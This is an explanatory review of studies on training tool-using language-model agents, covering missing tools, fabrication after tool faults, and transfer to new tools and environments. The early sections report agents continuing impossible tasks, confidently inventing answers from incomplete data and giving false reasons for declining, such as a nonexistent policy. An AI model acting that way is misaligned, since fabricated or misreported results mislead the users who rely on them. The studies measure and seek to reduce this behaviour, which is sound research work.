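Prompting did little to correct the trained model. Telling it not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide lowered its hallucination rate when no tool was available from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses (direct preference optimisation) lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the task reward fell from 0.45 to 0.34. This training taught the model both to admit when a tool was missing and to use one when it was available, so the trade-off didn't come simply from rewarding refusals everywhere.

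### Missing tools in newer models

The 7-billion-parameter models in these experiments were trained on only a few kinds of task. Newer models with much broader training still have trouble with impossible tasks, though some do much better. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested nine such models on 1,036 tasks from four benchmarks. To make each task impossible, they ran several strong models on the original, found the tools that every successful attempt had used, and removed them. People checked a sample of 283 altered tasks and found that about 94% were impossible.

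The prompt told each model to judge whether the task was feasible before starting and to stop if a necessary tool was missing. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued in 23.5% of cases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 54.6% and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. The models had more trouble with simulated customer service, where a task may need many dependent calls. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly continued on 99.1% of those tasks.

Models that solved more of the solvable tasks weren't always better at stopping when a task was impossible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved the largest share of solvable tasks, 59.6%, but continued on impossible ones more than twice as often as GPT-5.5, which solved 51.1%. Turning on a model's reasoning mode helped it stop, which conflicts with the view that reasoning always makes this problem worse. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6% to 17.5%.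 These results don't isolate the effect of RL, because the nine models differ in many other ways. The rates also don't measure how often models invent answers, because a model that continues may still admit failure later.

### Invented answers after real system faults

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured invented answers. They gave agents 30 tasks with real files, databases, a command line and a local web server. The researchers introduced nine kinds of fault, such as a locked database, a file the agent had no permission to read, and a query that returned only some of the rows. Every task had another way to get the answer. The table shows the results of 2,100 runs with faults.

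| Agent | Invented or wrong answer | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

In 6% to 26% of runs, the agent confidently gave a wrong or unsupported answer. Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but invented answers more than three times as often, a difference that a recovery score alone would not show.

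The kind of fault affected the results even more than the choice of agent did. Incomplete data led to a false answer in 38.3% of runs. In one case, an agent received only half the rows and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750. When the system denied permission to read a file, agents gave a false answer in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%.

To check that the tool's reply was causing the false answers, Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit message that the data was unavailable. In 91% of runs with incomplete or corrupted data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, so repeated failed attempts were not the usual cause.

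Reasoning helped here too. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised the rate of false answers from 17.3% to 25.6% without changing the rate of correct ones. This doesn't directly contradict the results of Yin and colleagues, because reasoning while using a tool is different from RL that rewards reasoning, but it suggests that removing reasoning from a trained agent would be a poor remedy.

Telling the agent never to invent data lowered false answers to 13.7%, but did not help when the data was incomplete. The agent can't follow such an instruction if it doesn't detect that data is missing.

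### Giving the model a way to report failure

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* that a more specific instruction worked much better. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts such as an account balance or a flight's status and required it to call a tool, which always returned an unusable reply. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented an unsupported value without a warning or gave a false reason for declining, such as a nonexistent policy.

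The model gave no dishonest responses when the reply was marked as an error, but 45.3% of its responses were dishonest when the reply was marked as successful and the value was replaced with "REDACTED". In contrast, the narrowly trained SFT model in the OpenAgent tests invented distances even after an explicit error. A finished model with broader training may therefore handle clear errors well and still be unreliable when a failure looks like a success.

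Across all eight kinds of failure, 14.10% of responses were dishonest. When Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt requiring the model to write whether retrieval was OK or FAILED before it answered, the rate fell to 0.87%. Of 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse. The researchers attribute this to giving the model a named alternative to answering, which an instruction to rely on the tool's output doesn't provide. They also examined the prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks, and none included instructions for what to do when a tool failed.

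## How far training carries over to new tools and environments

In the OpenAgent tests, the RL model lost only 4% of its accuracy when the subject changed from places in Beijing to medical registration. But the new tools had the same structure as the old ones. A deployed agent may face much larger changes, and papers use the word "generalisation" for all of them. There are at least four kinds of transfer:

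- new tasks with the same tools, such as planning a connection after practising on single flights;
- new subject matter with the same tool, such as chemistry questions for a model that learned to use a code interpreter on mathematics;
- new tools with similar functions, such as a railway's `get_train_status` in place of the airline's lookup;
- new environments with different actions and replies, such as a shopping site where the model has to search and click.

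### New tasks with the same tools

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five simulated environments. In WebShop the agent uses a shopping site, and in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts items as in the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid and picks up objects.

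The researchers divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded. They then trained one copy on easy tasks and another on hard ones. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on held-out hard tasks. WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, so their scores aren't success rates.

| Environment | Starting model | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
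|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60.1 points. In WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, training on easy tasks produced more than 90% of the gain that training on hard tasks did. The model probably learned mostly how the environment works, such as which actions it accepts and what its responses mean, which helps at any difficulty. Agents also took fewer turns after training. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 4.2 turns per task after training on easy BabyAI tasks, down from 10.8.

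In SearchQA, easy tasks gave only about two-thirds of the gain that hard ones did. A search engine has a very simple interface, so there may be less to learn about the interface and more about writing good queries.

### New subjects with the same tool

In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to use a Python interpreter only on mathematics problems. The reward was +1 or −1 for the answer, plus a score between −1 and +1 for the format of the tool calls. They then tested the models on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), TheoremQA (questions that require a theorem) and WebInstruct (questions from several subjects).

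| Model | Tool and training | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | No tool, no RL | 32.4 | 41.4 | 60.4 | 44.7 |
| 7B | Prompted to use the interpreter | 28.5 | 35.2 | 52.3 | 38.7 |
| 7B | RL with the interpreter | 35.6 | 50.3 | 73.6 | 53.2 |
| 32B | No tool, no RL | 38.6 | 48.2 | 68.5 | 51.8 |
| 32B | Prompted to use the interpreter | 35.1 | 42.8 | 61.9 | 46.6 |
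| 32B | RL with the interpreter | 46.4 | 57.4 | 82.3 | 62.0 |

Giving the untrained models an interpreter lowered their scores on all three tests. After RL on mathematics, models of both sizes used the interpreter and scored higher than they had without a tool. Three other RL methods that trained 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics also raised the average, to between 48.9 and 52.1, so the result doesn't depend on one RL method.

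It is less clear that the models transferred a skill in using tools. Chen and colleagues did not train a model on the same mathematics problems without the interpreter, and such a model might also have improved at reasoning in other subjects. The trained model scored around 80% on WebInstruct questions in each of business, physics, biology and philosophy, and Python probably would not help much with philosophy. WebInstruct also includes some mathematics, the subject the model was trained on.

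The untrained models may also have lost points for how they presented their answers. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 43.1 without a tool, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.9. The larger model would be expected to score higher if the test measured only mathematical ability. When training started from a base model, the format score soon rose from 0.3 to the maximum of 1.0. Some of the gain in other subjects may therefore come from learning the required format.

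Interface design also affected transfer. Trained without the two-part reward, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.2 on WebInstruct, almost the same as the untrained model without a tool. Without the structured prompt template, it scored 61.4.

### New tools with similar functions

An agent that meets an unfamiliar tool often has to try a call, read the error and revise the call. In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how training affects this process on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. They trained Qwen3.5 models on 90 tasks that never required Amazon or Gmail, then tested them on 168 tasks with the familiar apps and 417 that needed at least one of the two new ones. The models could look up the new tools' descriptions during the test.

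The researchers' method, ToolCompass, adds a second objective to RL. Before training, a language model sorts the tools into 14 functions, such as searching a list, sending a message or deleting an object. Thus `amazon.search_products` and `spotify.search_songs` belong to the same function although they come from different apps. For each call, the program takes the model's internal representation, a list of numbers, and converts it into a direction z. It also keeps a typical direction μ_k for each function k, and estimates the probability that the call belongs to function k as

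p(k | z) = exp(μ_k · z / τ) / Σ_j exp(μ_j · z / τ),

where τ controls how sharply the functions differ. Training raises the probability of the correct function, and a further term pushes different functions apart. After ordinary GRPO, the representations clustered by app. After ToolCompass, they clustered by function, which should make experience with one app's search tool more useful for another's.

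The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. MatchTIR is an RL method that rewards individual calls for matching a reference solution.

| Model | Training | Familiar apps | New apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | GRPO | 58.3 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MatchTIR | 69.1 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | ToolCompass | 70.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GRPO | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MatchTIR | 75.6 | 58.3 |
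| Qwen3.5-9B | ToolCompass | 78.2 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompted only | 70.2 | 63.1 |

MatchTIR did better than GRPO on familiar apps but worse on new ones. It rewards the model for following reference calls, which discourages other calls, and some of those are necessary with unfamiliar tools. On tasks with new apps, the smaller model made an average of 20.9 calls after MatchTIR, 31.6 after GRPO and 26.5 after ToolCompass. A judge model classed 4.2 of these calls as useful trials after MatchTIR, 10.5 after GRPO and 12.6 after ToolCompass. The smaller model also made 12.8 unproductive trials per task after GRPO, compared with 4.1 after ToolCompass.

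In one example, the agent had to buy a pair of earbuds on Amazon with the cheaper of two kinds of gift wrapping. The GRPO and ToolCompass models both tried to place the order with made-up identifiers for the payment card and address, got an error, and looked up the real ones. The ToolCompass model then checked two irrelevant pages and placed the order. The GRPO model read reviews, old purchases and recommendations until it ran out of turns, so it failed the task despite having recovered from the error.

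Fang and colleagues give no scores for the untrained Qwen models, so their results compare training methods but don't show how much RL improved on prompting. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) tested the untrained models on AppWorld in a different setup, which allows a rough estimate. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models solved 14.7% and 26.4% of the tasks with new apps. If the setups are at all comparable, Fang and colleagues' GRPO training on 90 tasks with other apps more than doubled both scores.

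The improvement may not depend on AppWorld's apps. Fang and colleagues also trained the smaller model with GRPO on FTRL, a set of multi-step questions with their own tools. The model then solved 53.0% of all AppWorld tasks, nearly as many as the model trained on AppWorld (57.2%).

The researchers also held out five subject areas within FTRL, and ToolCompass again did better than GRPO on tools from those areas (64.0 against 60.4 out of 100 for the smaller model). But this test had only 32 questions, and the researchers had chosen the training settings using the FTRL test data. A harder version held out every tool for three functions, including calculation. ToolCompass scored 60.4 and GRPO 56.7, which suggests that organising tools by function helps a little even with functions the model has not practised.

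### New environments

Xi and colleagues also tested each trained model in the four environments it had not trained in. The table gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
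| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Models improved by an average of 41.5 points in the environment they had trained in and by 3.4 points in the others. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the averages were 50.7 and 3.3. The small gains in other environments came mostly from BabyAI, where training in any of the other environments helped the 7-billion-parameter model. Without BabyAI as a test environment, the average gain falls to about 1.7 points.

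SearchQA and ALFWorld were the hardest to improve on through training in other environments. Both require exact actions and give the agent little help when it gets one wrong. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid action, so an agent new to the environment can't tell from the message what to change.

Training on SearchQA produced the largest gain in an unseen environment, raising the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In the researchers' example, the untrained model pasted the shopper's whole request into the search bar, got many irrelevant products and chose one from the wrong category. The model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and picked them out of the long results page. Writing a short query and reading a long reply are useful in both environments, but training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1 points, so a shared skill doesn't guarantee transfer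 in both directions.

Training in BabyAI, by contrast, cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to rely on this list and could no longer choose valid actions without it.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same model improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which don't list valid actions either. After BabyAI training, the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score nearly doubled, from 15.3 to 28.4, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. The researchers averaged eight attempts per task, which reduces noise in testing but not differences between training runs. The later version of the study, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, presented at ICML 2026, describes transfer to unseen environments as "unstable" instead of "weaker",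 which fits these reversals better.

Also training the model in the new environment was a much more reliable remedy. A model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 86.3 in WebShop and 82.5 in TextCraft, about the same as models trained in only one of the two. But the second round of training sometimes weakened the first skill. Training in SearchQA after TextCraft lowered the TextCraft score from 80.9 to 71.6. Adding BabyAI training to the TextCraft model also lowered its score in WebShop, where it had never trained, from 38.3 to 23.0.

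### When training elsewhere does harm

*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study at Meta by Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), found that performance in unseen environments usually fell as RL went on. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated laboratory) or Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). They repeated each experiment three times and averaged the success rates near the end of training.

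The untrained model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so further training could hardly lower its success rate there. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. One had 20 steps of RL in WebShop, and the other also had SFT on expert transcripts from SciWorld and on its own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives results for the starting model with SFT.

| Trained in | Gain there | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
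|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 60.6 | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 28.7 | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – |

All twelve scores in unseen environments fell, by an average of 4.4 points. Training on ALFWorld lowered scores the most, and training on SciWorld lowered them the least. Surface similarity between environments did not reduce the loss. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, but training on ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score more than training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle did.

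Liu and colleagues found that more information in each reply and greater planning difficulty were associated with smaller losses. They measured information in characters, which averaged 1,572 per reply in ALFWorld and between 2,851 and 3,114 in the other three environments. They measured planning difficulty by the number of steps the agent needed, counting failures as 50. WebShop averaged 33.9 steps and the others between 42.0 and 44.0. Sokoban and SciWorld scored high on both measures. An agent that must pick the relevant facts out of a long reply and plan many steps ahead may be practising skills that other environments also need.

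Four environments are too few to establish this, and the model also learned more in some than in others. It improved by 60.6 points in ALFWorld but only 20.2 in SciWorld, so ALFWorld training may have caused larger losses elsewhere because it changed the model more. To test this, the researchers trained for longer in SciWorld and Sokoban. As the gain in SciWorld grew from about 20 points to more than 40, the average loss elsewhere grew from 2.2 points to 4.0. In Sokoban, the gain grew from about 36 points to more than 66, and the loss from 3.7 to 4.7. Both losses were still smaller than the 6.7 points lost through ALFWorld training, so the environment seems to matter as well as the amount of training.

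#### Adding distractions

The researchers then changed the amount of information directly by adding irrelevant text to the environment's replies in half of the training rollouts. The text described details such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. In the flight lookup, each status reply might also include the meal menu and the aircraft's age.

Models trained with distractions scored higher in unseen environments than models trained without them in 11 of 15 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.8 points over all 15. The largest gain was in WebShop, for the starting model without SFT. After Sokoban training, it scored 24.8 on WebShop if trained with distractions and 15.0 if trained without them, but it had scored 34.4 before the training. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the model trained with distractions still scored lower than the starting model.

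Adding a little irrelevant text did not noticeably help, and adding too much made the tasks hard to learn. The method might help with the wordy requests that hurt the RL model in the OpenAgent tests, but Liu and colleagues added text to the environment's replies and did not test altered requests.

#### Reasoning and earlier training

Written reasoning before each action had a larger effect. After ALFWorld training, the model with SFT scored 30.5 in WebShop when it reasoned and 1.0 when it acted directly. After SciWorld training, it scored 19.8 in ALFWorld with reasoning and 6.2 without. Reasoning mattered much less in the training environment. In Sokoban, the model that acted directly gained 60.7 points, while the model that reasoned gained 35.7.

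The researchers suggest that a model without reasoning learns shortcuts that work only where it trained. But they switched reasoning off in both training and testing, so the low scores may partly reflect the lack of reasoning during the test. A few scores in unseen environments also rose without reasoning. For instance, the Sokoban score of the WebShop-trained model with SFT rose from 9.0 to 12.5.

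SFT before RL helped preserve the skills it covered. After RL on Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 34.4 to 15.0 without SFT, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 with it. The pattern reversed for Sokoban, which was not in the SFT data. After RL on WebShop, the Sokoban score barely changed without SFT (12.5 to 12.8), but fell from 14.1 to 9.0 with it.

### Why some training transfers and some does not

The results from Meta seem to contradict those of Xi and colleagues on WebShop and ALFWorld, which both studies included. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, training on ALFWorld raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3. In Meta's experiments, it lowered the WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.2 for one starting model and from 38.3 to 30.5 for the other.

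The models' prior training could explain the difference. The Llama model had learned WebShop in a short round of earlier training, and a skill learned so recently may be easy to overwrite. The Qwen models had no special preparation, so practice in any environment could teach them the basics of acting in a loop, such as writing one valid action at a time. The studies also used different model families, prompts and scoring rules, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

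Across all the studies, transfer depended heavily on how much of the interaction stayed the same. In the mathematics study, the subject changed but the interpreter, the call format and the way to submit an answer did not. In AppWorld, the tools changed, but the agent still wrote Python code and looked up each tool in the same way. Moving from ALFWorld to WebShop changes the available actions, the replies and the goal, and habits that helped in one can be useless or harmful in the other. Only the transfer from FTRL to AppWorld fits this pattern less well, because the call format did change. But both consist of calls to documented tools, so they are more alike than a grid world and a shopping site.

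On this evidence, a model trained on the airline's lookup would probably handle a railway's lookup well if the harness presented both the same way. Its training would be a poor predictor of how well it used the railway's website, where it would have to click through pages.

The same applies to recovering from errors. The models that persisted after tool errors in AgentRobustBench had learned to do so from altered prompts, but the calls and the harness stayed the same. Xi and colleagues found that a model trained on SearchQA refined its query after a failed search, while one trained in ALFWorld repeated nearly the same search until it failed. Both models could read the reply, but only the SearchQA model had learned from training how to respond to it.

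### Training on many environments

Models trained in one environment are a poor guide to current commercial models, whose developers train them on many different tools. Several studies from 2026 increased the number of training environments to see whether variety helps.

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools, based on descriptions of real services. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, first by SFT on 40,000 transcripts and then by GRPO on 5,000 tasks. As the number of environments grew from zero to 1,978, the average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with most of the gain coming from the first 500 environments. The 18.4% score is from before any of this training, so the rise combines the effects of variety, practice and imitation of a stronger model.

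*EnvFactory* (2026) describes SFT followed by RL on 50, 75 and 85 environments. Scores on multi-turn BFCL rose with each increase in environments for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The second increase raised scores less than the first, which the paper presents as diminishing returns, but it added only 10 environments, compared with 25 for the first.

The largest model in these studies is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. *ToolSpace* (2026) reports fine-tuning it on synthetic data from different fractions of a collection of environments, ranging from one-sixteenth to the whole. Performance fluctuated as the fraction grew but was best with the full collection. It rose more slowly on a banking test that relies on a narrow set of tools.

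Szot and colleagues at Apple ran the most controlled comparison. They generated 64 apps with 10,472 tools and 458,752 tasks, then trained 849 models of four sizes on different selections. This let them hold the number of tasks constant and compare training on more apps with training on more tasks per app.

The 9-billion-parameter model did best with tasks from only eight apps when it trained on 64 to 512 tasks, and with tasks from all 64 apps when it trained on 4,096 or more. A model apparently needs some practice with each set of tools before variety helps. With many tasks, it also helped to repeat a task with different data in the app's database, and to fill the database with irrelevant entries. The benefit of irrelevant entries is consistent with the Meta experiments on distractions.

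The researchers summarised the results in a formula for the expected score on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν.

Here A is the number of apps, S the number of databases per task, D the amount of data in each database and T the number of tasks per app. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The first factor sets a ceiling that rises with variety, and the second determines how close the model gets to it. For training runs with up to 16 times as much computation as those used to fit it, the formula was off by an average of 0.029, compared with 0.171 for a formula based only on the total number of tasks.

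The next table compares two ways of choosing 32,768 tasks. The narrow selection had 32 apps with 1,024 tasks each. The varied selection had 64 apps with 128 tasks each, four databases per task and more irrelevant data. The tests used apps and tools absent from training.

| Test | Model size | Untrained | Narrow | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, new apps | 4B | 14.7 | 38.4 | 45.0 |
| AppWorld, new apps | 9B | 26.4 | 53.0 | 56.2 |
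| AppWorld, new apps | 27B | 61.5 | 73.8 | 74.1 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 4B | 27.3 | 44.9 | 48.8 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 9B | 39.3 | 47.5 | 49.9 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 27B | 54.4 | 59.6 | 61.5 |
| ASTRA-Bench | 4B | 57.4 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| ASTRA-Bench | 9B | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.5 |
| ASTRA-Bench | 27B | 80.2 | 77.3 | 79.3 |

The varied selection did better in every row, but most of the improvement occurred with either selection. For the largest model, variety added only 0.3 points on AppWorld. On ASTRA-Bench, which tests an assistant with access to a user's personal data, the largest model did slightly worse after training on either selection than before training. A large amount of data didn't guarantee transfer either. After training on NVIDIA's Nemotron-Agentic data, 335,000 transcripts with simulated tools, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models scored lower than before training in five of eight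 comparisons.

These 849 models were trained by SFT on successful transcripts from GLM-5.2, because running RL for every selection would have taken too much compute. The best-controlled evidence that variety helps therefore comes from SFT rather than RL. The studies that used RL combined it with SFT and tested models of at most 14 billion parameters, and none separated the effect of RL from that of imitation while holding the amount of training constant. For the largest commercial models, only totals are available, such as the 51 million sandboxes used for Kimi K3. These show how much training a model received, but not how much the variety contributed to its skill with a new tool.
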